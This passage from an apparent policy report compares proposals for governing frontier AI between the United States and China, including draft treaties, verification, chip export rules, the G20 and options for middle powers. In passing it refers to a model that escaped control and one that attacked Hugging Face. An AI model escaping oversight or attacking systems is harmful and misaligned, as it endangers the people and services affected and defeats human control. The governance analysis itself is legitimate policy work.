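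Countries that join later will also want to know who can change the rules. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the two powers decide whether to admit others to the executive council, and the council can amend the treaty by itself. A member outside the council, such as Brazil, could suggest changes but would have no vote. The Montreal Protocol offers a fairer way to update a threshold. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers if two-thirds agree, including majorities of both the developing countries and the other members. The decision then binds all members without further ratification.

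### Why would other countries join?

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from outsiders within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports from outsiders of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Outsiders could get an exemption by showing that they met the treaty's limits. As more countries joined, the remaining outsiders had fewer suppliers and customers.

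To help developing countries, members also gave them ten extra years to make the first cuts, and in 1990 agreed to create a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member had joined by 2009.

Restricting access to AI chips could provide similar pressure. Scher and colleagues' draft would normally allow chip sales between members and prohibit sales to outsiders. This could work against most countries because production depends on TSMC and on a single Dutch company, ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It would work less well against China, which already faces American export limits and is building its own chip industry.

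Trade limits would be much harder to enforce on AI itself than on goods like refrigerators, which customs officers can stop, because people can download a model from anywhere. Manufacturers could also replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas a country that gave up frontier AI might have no adequate substitute. Another possible incentive is market access. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), suggest that a group of countries should admit only AI companies that accept testing and independent audits.

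The NPT shows how a bargain of this kind can cause resentment. Its nuclear members promised talks on disarmament, but more than fifty years later they still have hundreds or thousands of warheads each. Partly out of frustration, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The NPT also promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but countries outside the treaty sometimes got it too. In 2008, the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their export rules, although it had never joined the NPT.

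Scher and colleagues' draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its training limit also applies to the United States and China. But a laboratory in Brazil would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. The United States and China would also be the only members guaranteed to receive all the information the treaty's technical body collected.

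### Three proposals

The September 2026 declaration "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is much less demanding than the draft treaty. Leaders of countries including Germany, Kenya and Singapore signed it, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify how well each country regulates civilian AI.

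| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Trager and colleagues' organisation | The leaders' call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training, chips and research | Minimum standards for civilian AI | Published safety protocols, mandatory testing, incident reports |
| Verification | Inspections, chip monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers | Reviews of national regulation, not of individual companies | Outside review; the UN would consider a body to check compliance |
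| Membership | Led by the United States and China, open to others | Countries that meet the standards get certificates | 22 leaders at first, later more than 30; no signature from the US or China |
| Incentives | Chips for members, few or none for outsiders | Limits on trade with uncertified countries | None in The Tribune's account |

The draft treaty is the only one of the three with detailed rules for rivals that distrust each other. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes, even against countries that had never joined. Scher and colleagues want these powers in writing to deter cheating. But many governments would hesitate to pre-approve an attack on another country's data centre, and a mistaken accusation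 could start a war.

Certification would be less intrusive, but a certificate would be only as reliable as the regulator behind it. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that some Chinese regulators lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It also notes that Chinese nuclear regulators work with IAEA inspectors, so foreign inspection is possible in China when the arrangements are specific.

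The leaders' call has the most political support but leaves the hardest choices to later negotiations. The Indian Express commentary *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes combining national law, agreed thresholds for testing, compulsory incident reports and a scientific body. Only the most capable systems would face international monitoring of their compute. This would spare most countries intrusive inspections, and governments could start with the easier duties while engineers worked on the harder checks.

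### Is it too early to prepare?

Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. In remarks reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, the former White House official, gave as a reason for doubt that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would therefore have to give up that hope if AI were limited at present levels, while a looser limit would mean the United States had to accept a shrinking lead. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

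Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments agreed on the nuclear accident convention within five months of Chernobyl, but that convention did not depend on untested technology. If leaders wanted to limit AI training next year, engineers could not develop a reliable way to verify compliance in five months.

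There is a case for starting verification research now. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which compares nuclear arms control with AI, recommends developing inspection methods that protect secrets and setting up a partial system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the will. Fortune (2026) reported that a July 2026 letter from AI workers called for tools that could show whether a slowdown was really happening and hold every company to the same rules. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, proposes cooperation on methods that both countries could trust. The researchers acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need testing with public authorities and companies.

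Research on better monitoring tools can remove a technical excuse for refusing a limit, but it cannot make a government want one. For example, governments have built a worldwide network of more than 300 stations and laboratories to monitor the comprehensive nuclear test ban. The network has detected North Korea's tests, but the treaty is still not in force.

The research does not need a treaty, however. Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China could first tell each other about major training runs and then test verification methods together, using standard reports that other countries could adopt. Before either government accepted any limit, the two could begin with one data centre in each country, running a model that anyone can download.

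## Do Washington and Beijing want wider rules?

The American and Chinese governments both want wider international cooperation on AI, but they disagree about what kind. The Trump administration opposes international bodies with power over AI and prefers voluntary principles and groups that it leads. The Chinese government wants global rules with the United Nations at the centre, though it has rarely explained what those rules would require of Chinese developers. Neither government wants to slow AI development, so neither backs a treaty limiting how companies train their models.

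### What Trump opposes

In mid-September 2026, Trump pushed back against calls for AI safety regulation three times in three days. He argued that the only "guardrail" AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). On 29 September, days after agreeing to the dialogue, he rejected the idea of governing AI jointly with Xi.

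Trump gave his most formal statement on the subject in his speech to APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called AI "almost completely good" but warned that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then declared his opposition to "globalist regulation", according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* and the long extract in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust regulation" instead.

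More accounts have Trump objecting to "globalist" rules than to "robust" ones. He might accept strict national rules if he objects only to globalist ones, but would probably reject both if he objects to robust rules. However, he also opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", which is broad enough to cover national rules too.

On the same day, he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters, adds that he meant guardrails on at least a minimal basis. When NBC asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. His later openness to guardrails is therefore compatible with supporting only an incident channel, and is weak evidence that he would accept anything stricter.

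### The American G20 presidency

The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and has cut its working groups from sixteen to four, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. American officials want the innovation group, which covers AI, to promote the use of new technology and prevent differing national rules from holding companies back.

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official announced that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Stan points out that this request concerned institutions, not the content of any rule. Without such a body, there is no one to write international rules later. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

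The ministers adopted two texts, neither of which creates an oversight body. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while allowing for international discussions. The ministers wanted new regulation to cover only problems that existing law cannot handle, and asked governments to consider what could be lost by adopting a technology late. International cooperation was to be voluntary. In the longer G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026), they affirmed that consumers would choose the best AI models through market competition. Neither text deals with frontier models or AI incidents.

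China evidently accepted this language. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that members agreed to the innovation statement, whereas China accepted only part of a finance ministers' statement. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Agreement was probably easier because the ministers were discussing growth. Still, Beijing has now endorsed a text that leaves each country to make its own AI rules, even though it wants global ones.

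As of 4 December, the G20 leaders had not met in Miami, so they had made no summit decision on AI. Negotiators planned a last round of talks on the leaders' declaration for 11 and 12 December. *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (Осколкова, 2026) reports that they disagreed over American proposals to revise world trade rules. The US administration has also decided not to invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who normally attend, according to *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (Cotidianul, 2026), which cites Reuters. A proposal that needed international staff to carry it out would probably do badly at such a summit.

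The most important AI discussion at the G20 summit in Miami may be between Trump and Xi, outside the main sessions. At the end of June, a member of one delegation complained that the Americans were treating the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi" (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). The other G20 members would have no part in what the two leaders agreed.

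### Why warn Beijing but oppose global regulation?

Bessent has emphasized cooperation more than Trump has. In September he said that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and a "bifurcation of our two systems", meaning a split into separate technologies. He expected the talks to cover both models that anyone can download and those that companies keep private, as Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026). In the same statement he stressed that the United States remained the leader in AI.

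Bessent's position and Trump's are consistent if "regulation" means outside control over what American companies build. A warning about an incident does not restrict what OpenAI can train. American officials would decide what each warning contained, and the president could abandon the arrangement at any time. In an international body, other governments could vote for rules that would mainly burden American companies, because the United States has most of the world's AI compute. Trump also fears that joint rules would help Chinese companies catch up, but a warning about an escaped model would not necessarily do so.

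The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because the channel depends on reports from American companies and no federal law specifically requires those reports. A reporting law would be a form of regulation, though a light one. If Trump opposes even that, what the US can share through the channel will depend on what companies choose to disclose. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, and communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

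Washington does not object to all multilateral arrangements. At the G7 summit in June, the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Curi and Caputo. The administration thus seems willing to spread common standards if it leads the work, which differs from what Beijing offers at the UN.

### Congress and the companies

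Much of the recent criticism in Congress is that the administration has been too soft on China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. Business Standard reports that members who favour a tougher line are again pushing for stricter export controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflict, expects more pressure from Democrats after the new Congress takes office in January, according to The Straits Times. Even if critics in Congress support an incident channel, the tighter chip limits they want may make Beijing less willing to cooperate on one.

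Heads of AI companies have criticised the administration for almost the opposite reason. Some of the most prominent want more government oversight, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). Curi and Caputo report that AI chief executives have also called on the United States and China to coordinate on safety standards, and that the administration flatly rejected industry calls to slow development, citing the race with China.

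These calls may be sincere and still serve the companies' interests. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so it has good reason to want the same rule to apply to all of them, including Chinese ones. The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was its most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. He resigned in November amid a personal scandal that also involved suspicions of Chinese espionage, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. His departure removed an influential voice against tighter controls while the two governments were preparing for Shenzhen.

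### What Beijing asks for

Xi first spoke publicly about WAICO, China's new AI organisation, at the APEC summit in South Korea in November 2025. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). WAICO's announced priorities are more modest and do not include limits on frontier models.

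Chinese officials also object to groups that leave China out. On 16 November, spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. The state media account Yuyuan Tantian called in October for more countries to have a voice, because whole societies would suffer if AI endangered public safety or deepfakes damaged trust. According to Lianhe Zaobao, which summarises the account's argument, Xi told his hosts at the White House in September that the two AI powers had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage the technology well. His statement gives the two countries a special role, and Beijing has not explained how it would share that role with other UN members.

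When American companies called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and urged "open and inclusive development" of AI, according to Curi and Caputo. Beijing reached the same conclusion as Trump, but probably for a different reason. Trump wants to protect an American lead, while a pause now would leave China behind. Beijing also tells poorer countries that AI can help them develop, and a campaign to slow AI would undermine that message.

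### Two readings of China's position

Chinese officials say they want common rules because AI risks cross borders and every country should have a say. Guterres gave this view some support by attending WAICO's founding. The state media proposals for the November talks also support it, since they include consequences for failing to report an incident. A government interested only in publicity would have little reason to propose rules that would also bind its own companies.

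More sceptical observers think China is seeking influence and relief from American export controls. Reuters described Xi's 2025 proposal as part of an effort to position China as an alternative to the United States. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option, The Straits Times reports. She was explaining Xi's warmth towards Trump rather than Chinese policy at the UN, but China's 2024 UN resolution on AI also echoed its complaints about those controls.

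The two readings can both be true, since a government can want common rules and also want them to favour its companies. It would be easier to tell them apart if China had often had to choose between a rule and its developers' interests. It faced such a choice at the 2024 Seoul summit and did not sign the ministers' promise on severe risks, which counts somewhat against the favourable reading. A better test would be whether Beijing agreed to warn other governments about accidents with Chinese models, including those that anyone can download.

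### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. They took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier American controls dealt mostly with shipments of chips and servers, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in another country. The new rule is meant to stop this on a large scale.

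The rule sets its limit in *total processing performance*, a measure the department uses for the power of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units (roughly 760 Nvidia H100s) to a company based in China or another restricted country, or to a foreign subsidiary of such a company. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between buildings.

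National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving restricted customers. Suppliers have to obtain records of how data centres check their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide them, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

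These checks could help identify who rents large amounts of computing power, which is information a binding agreement on AI would also need. But Washington is collecting it to restrict China, which gives Beijing a reason to distrust similar records if they are later proposed for verification.

The rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a high risk that traders will divert the chips to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Brazil and Indonesia have signed the WAICO agreement, and Chinese diplomats can point to the rule as evidence that access to American technology is unreliable.

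China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of applying its own law to other countries' trade, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but asked for consultation. Both ministries claimed that the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed. The September AI clauses do not mention chips, so the officials presumably meant the wider understandings about trade and stable relations.

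Bessent is responsible for both the restrictions and the talks. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to Katten. Politico reported that Bessent pushed it through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that domestic pressure and struggles between departments had driven the decision.

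A minister in charge of both subjects could trade relief on chips for commitments on safety, but could also hold up the safety talks over the chip dispute. Beijing has kept the two subjects separate so far. Xi still met Trump on 19 November, whereas in 2022 China cancelled military maritime talks over a visit to Taiwan. The next difficult period comes in January, when the trade truce expires on the 10th and public comment on the chip rule closes on the 19th.

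### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, the day before it released the chip rule, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners in Pax Silica, a group it leads: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the group, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Dutch support would be especially useful because the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chip-printing machines.

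The San Francisco Declaration covers sensitive technology, including software, materials and knowledge, which the signatories promised to protect from theft and smuggling. It also covers the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. The signatories called for joint action against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies", terms that American officials often use about China. They agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI, supply chains and security.

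When the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, it said the group was not meant to isolate any one country. Asked about the declaration, Mao Ning objected to exclusive groupings. Her criticism has some merit, because a group formed to reduce dependence on rivals cannot easily admit the main rival. China's alternative, WAICO, is more open on paper because any state can apply to join, but the United States has shown no interest in doing so.

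The declaration does not prevent its signatories from cooperating with China on safety. Six of the ten also belong to the international network that tests AI models, and testing methods are a separate subject from chip smuggling. But these relationships have become complicated. Singapore, for example, has hosted American and Chinese safety researchers, and it signed the declaration on 15 November. A day later, Washington named it as one of the five countries through which chips might reach China.

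### What both governments could accept

A short voluntary text that created no new body and left enforcement to each country would fit what both governments have said. Incident warnings are the best subject for it because both sides have already promised them to each other. Other countries could join without Washington giving anyone authority over American companies, and Beijing could present the result as giving more countries a voice.

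Exchanges on testing could also fit language that both governments accepted in Chapel Hill. The G20 ministers encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI" and noted that AI could reduce duplicate testing. A common method for comparing test results would serve both aims. But the ministers were not writing about dangerous abilities, so Washington or Beijing could still object if someone used the phrase to introduce tests of AI models' biological weapons skills.

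Washington and Beijing would find it harder to agree on a forum than on a text. China wants the UN at the centre, while the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. The two governments could follow the example of their paired UN resolutions of 2024. Washington could present a text to the G20 and Beijing a matching one to the UN, provided the definitions and deadlines were identical.

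The table compares the two governments' public positions as of early December 2026.

| Subject | Washington | Beijing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings between the two about serious incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Overlap, with the details unsettled |
| Opening those warnings to other countries | No stated position | Wants more countries heard, but has made no specific offer | Unknown |
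| A legal duty on companies to report | Trump opposes "anything to control" AI; no position on this duty | State media propose binding requirements | Unknown |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | Promises more AI cooperation without naming testing | Possible overlap |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent reports an agreement on military decisions | Xi wants AI under human control; no published military commitment | Partial overlap |
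| Slowing AI development | Rejects it | Rejects it | Overlap, against limits |
| Voluntary principles that leave rules to each country | Promoted them at the G20 | Accepted them at the G20 | Overlap |
| New international bodies for AI | Opposes bodies that would oversee it | Founded WAICO and wants the UN at the centre | Conflict |
| Limits on models that anyone can download | Wants to discuss such models; no proposed limit | Supports open development; no stated position on limits | Unknown |
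| Chip export controls | Tightened them in November | Calls them coercion and threatens countermeasures | Conflict |
| Trading chip relief for safety commitments | No public offer | No public request in those terms | Unknown |

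## What can other countries do while the two powers talk?

Countries outside the US–China talks can influence the rules while they are still being drafted, but they probably cannot limit the strongest models without the cooperation of at least one of the two powers. EU law already applies to American and Chinese developers that sell there, and the Dutch government controls exports of machines that every maker of the most advanced chips needs. For most governments, the easiest useful step is to draft definitions now in forums that include more countries, and ask the two powers to exchange drafts with those forums.

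Much of what other countries can do depends on the middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulations give it some say over how companies use their models. Such a country can regulate a model only after a company elsewhere has built it.

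### The objection to a deal between two

The main complaint is that the US and China may write rules that other countries have to follow. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, accuses them of building "a private room for themselves" and warns that talks about stability could turn into an effort to set such rules. India also worries that AI governance could make the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it permanent.

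European politicians talk more about dependence. In a speech at Chatham House, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compared computing power to emergency supplies and warned that a country without enough of an essential good risks "having its choices narrowed by somebody else". In Southeast Asia, the two powers are competing for partners. According to CNA's *US-China AI race*, the United States began in July to offer governments there money and technical help to use American AI in public services, while China promotes WAICO.

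Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that middle-income countries, including those in Latin America, could be confined to less valuable work such as hosting data centres. South Africa and Kenya signed the September leaders' call for control of frontier models. The call asks for countries in all regions to have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Without that access, Kenya's government would have to take a foreign developer's word that its model was safe.

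Some governments also fear that the powers will trade away their interests. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit unnerved smaller countries for this reason. The fear has a precedent in arms control. In October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev provisionally agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe but let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia. Japan and China objected. Gorbachev gave up the Asian missiles in July 1987, partly because a complete ban was easier to verify, and the treaty signed that December banned such missiles everywhere. Japan could object in time because it knew what the two sides were discussing.

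There is good reason to include China and the United States in drafting safety rules, but it does not justify excluding everyone else. The usual argument is that the rules cannot work without the two powers. The Indian Express points out that people across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use Chinese models with downloadable weights, which rules for Western developers would not cover.

### A coalition without the two powers

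Middle powers could agree among themselves first and invite the United States and China later. In a speech quoted by Hague (2026), Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called for coalitions on particular issues among partners who "share enough common ground to act together". He also signed the September call, which Finland and Norway launched. Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

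*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much stronger coalition, with a binding agreement that would work roughly like this:

1. Members accept a system for verifying that nobody among them is developing superintelligence.
2. The agreement takes effect once they have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
3. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
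4. If an outsider crosses a published red line, all members respond together with penalties that rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.
5. As more countries join, staying out becomes more expensive, until one superpower joins and leaves the other isolated.

The population threshold is harder to meet than it looks. The twenty countries whose leaders first signed the September call have about 15% of world output but only about 6% of the world's people. The EU and India together would pass both thresholds, though narrowly on output, but India did not sign the call. Without India, even the EU, Japan, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Mexico combined would fall just short on population.

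The case for such drastic measures comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. The paper assumes that governments fail to coordinate and that access to AI matters far more than anything else to which countries prevail. Once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage keeps growing until no rival can resist the leader. Middle powers can then only ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence, which the team calls the "Vassal's Wager". These results follow largely from the assumptions. If rivals could quickly copy the leader's advances, or if progress slowed, middle powers would have more time and less reason to risk a trade war.

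In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht attributes the coalition proposal to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. He calls it admirably honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but considers it an "impossible sell" because it offers no way to back down and each member could gain a lot by leaving. The United States could, for example, offer Canada or Japan a private deal on trade or defence. Leicht's objection is convincing for a coalition that threatens economic isolation, but much less so for one that only shares tests and incident reports, because a member would gain little by leaving it.

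The market-access condition that LaForge and Orr suggest could be a safety certificate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies block AI agents that lack one. Blocking them would put commercial pressure on developers and leave each government free to decide what happens inside its own borders, but it would also deny the coalition's companies some of the best tools. The pressure would be stronger if members had another supplier.

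The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia share the costs of developing their own frontier models. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* argues that they are unlikely to catch up, and recommends investing in things that complement AI, such as factories, robots and semiconductors. Forethought's advice seems better for most countries, because a model that was a year behind could still run public services in an emergency but would give its owners little influence over how frontier AI is developed.

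### Does EU law work abroad?

The *Brussels effect* occurs when companies or governments outside the EU adopt its rules. A company may follow an EU rule everywhere because a separate European product would cost too much, and other governments may copy the law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, thinks the effect could be strong for frontier AI because the EU's rules may offer the first widely adopted working definitions of terms such as "systemic risk".

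The effect should be strong for tests that companies run before release, since they usually train one model for all markets. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a model that could interpret images, saying that European regulation was too unpredictable.

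The evidence from other governments is mixed as well. The EU's AI Act is set to become law in Norway, according to Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, but this is weak evidence because Norway has agreed to adopt most of the EU's single market rules. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is better evidence. Like the EU's, it puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems and on models trained with very large amounts of compute. Japan passed a law in 2025 that relies on voluntary cooperation and has no fines.

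Leicht argues that the Brussels effect works best when few politicians are paying attention, as when the EU wrote its data protection law. AI now gets a lot of attention. He expects that if the code of practice became a real burden, an American developer would ask Washington to intervene and the EU would give way. He adds that the EU has delayed enforcement of the AI Act several times. A European ban on training certain models would therefore probably fail, but a requirement to document tests has a better chance because the largest developers already do much of this work.

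The AI Act could also help with incident warnings. It requires developers of the most powerful models sold in the EU to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the EU could learn of a failure from the company even if Washington and Beijing told nobody. Confidentiality rules limit what the EU can pass on, but it could agree with partners in advance on a short warning that contained no trade secrets. The reporting duty might not cover an incident involving a model not yet on the European market, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

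### Chip machines and other supplies

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) recommends, among other strategies, that middle powers specialise in one part of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands has the strongest such position because of ASML. German mirrors, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory chips are also hard to replace. Vietnam wants to raise its share of chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), but customers can more easily find other countries to do that work.

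The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, mainly because of American pressure. The Netherlands would find it much harder to pressure the United States, because ASML makes the light source for these machines in San Diego and Washington claims the right to control foreign products that contain American technology. A Dutch embargo would also take effect slowly. Chip factories could keep running their existing machines for some time, although they would need spare parts and servicing, and AI companies could keep using the chips they already have.

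Countries that use this kind of leverage can also expect retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage, but thinks using it to stop AI development would be "economically suicidal".

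A smaller demand would be easier to defend. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could jointly ask for a seat at technical meetings on incident reporting in return for their continued help with chip controls. Japan and South Korea already belong to Pax Silica, so they could raise the request there without threatening anyone. If Washington refused, it would be asking for their cooperation while denying them information about the risks.

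### Places to meet

A neutral host lets officials and experts keep meeting when a visit to Washington or Beijing would be politically difficult. The two governments held their 2024 talks in Geneva, and Singapore has brought together scientists from both countries. The Atlas Institute (2025) describes Singapore as a place where international talent can gather "without triggering geopolitical tensions". Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called for practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries when he signed the September call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

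There are already twelve sets of track two talks on AI between China and the West, according to a Concordia AI count cited by Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. A host country could add continuity. It could keep the records, circulate drafts between sessions and invite experts from countries that cannot afford their own series of meetings. Such meetings could develop the proposal for a light global compact on extreme AI risk that Thomas Greminger, head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). The compact would include shared definitions, minimum safeguards and arrangements for responding together.

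But a host cannot make either government answer. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line meant for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. A third country might still have carried a message, as Switzerland did for decades between the United States and Iran.

A host country can also lose its reputation for neutrality. Russia stopped treating Switzerland as neutral after it adopted EU sanctions over Ukraine in 2022. Singapore has signed both the leaders' call and the American-led declaration on supply chains, and Beijing could use either as a reason to prefer another host. Having several hosts would help because the meetings would not depend on one country's relations with both powers.

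### Could California go first?

California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested that the state could build trust and a framework for cooperation, then extend it to others. Lianhe Zaobao bases this on a Chinese state media account's summary of a conversation with him, so his own wording may have been more cautious. California would be an unusually important local partner because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

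Under California's frontier AI law, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymous summary each year. California could agree on common categories with a Chinese city or with other governments, so that their summaries were comparable. These summaries could show which kinds of failure a warning system ought to cover, though an annual summary would be no use in an emergency.

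The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress to approve their binding agreements with foreign governments, but states can usually make looser arrangements. California has signed climate agreements with Chinese national and provincial bodies since 2013, and in 2014 it linked its carbon market with Québec's. The first Trump administration sued over that link in 2019 and lost in a federal trial court the following year. Local agreements like this can gain and lose members quickly. Ontario joined the market in 2018 but left within months, after a change of government.

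AI is more sensitive than carbon permits because it also involves national security. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A California agreement on AI's dangerous cyber skills would be an obvious target for the task force, and a Chinese city would need Beijing's permission to join. California could more safely share published reports and methods for counting incidents.

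### Running bilateral and wider talks together

Other countries can hold wider talks alongside the bilateral ones and exchange drafts with them, without waiting for the two powers or trying to replace them. The UN took a similar approach to cyber security. After talks in a small expert group broke down in 2017, according to The Indian Express, the General Assembly set up both a new expert group backed by the United States and a working group sponsored by Russia and open to every UN member. In 2021 both groups reaffirmed the same eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave.

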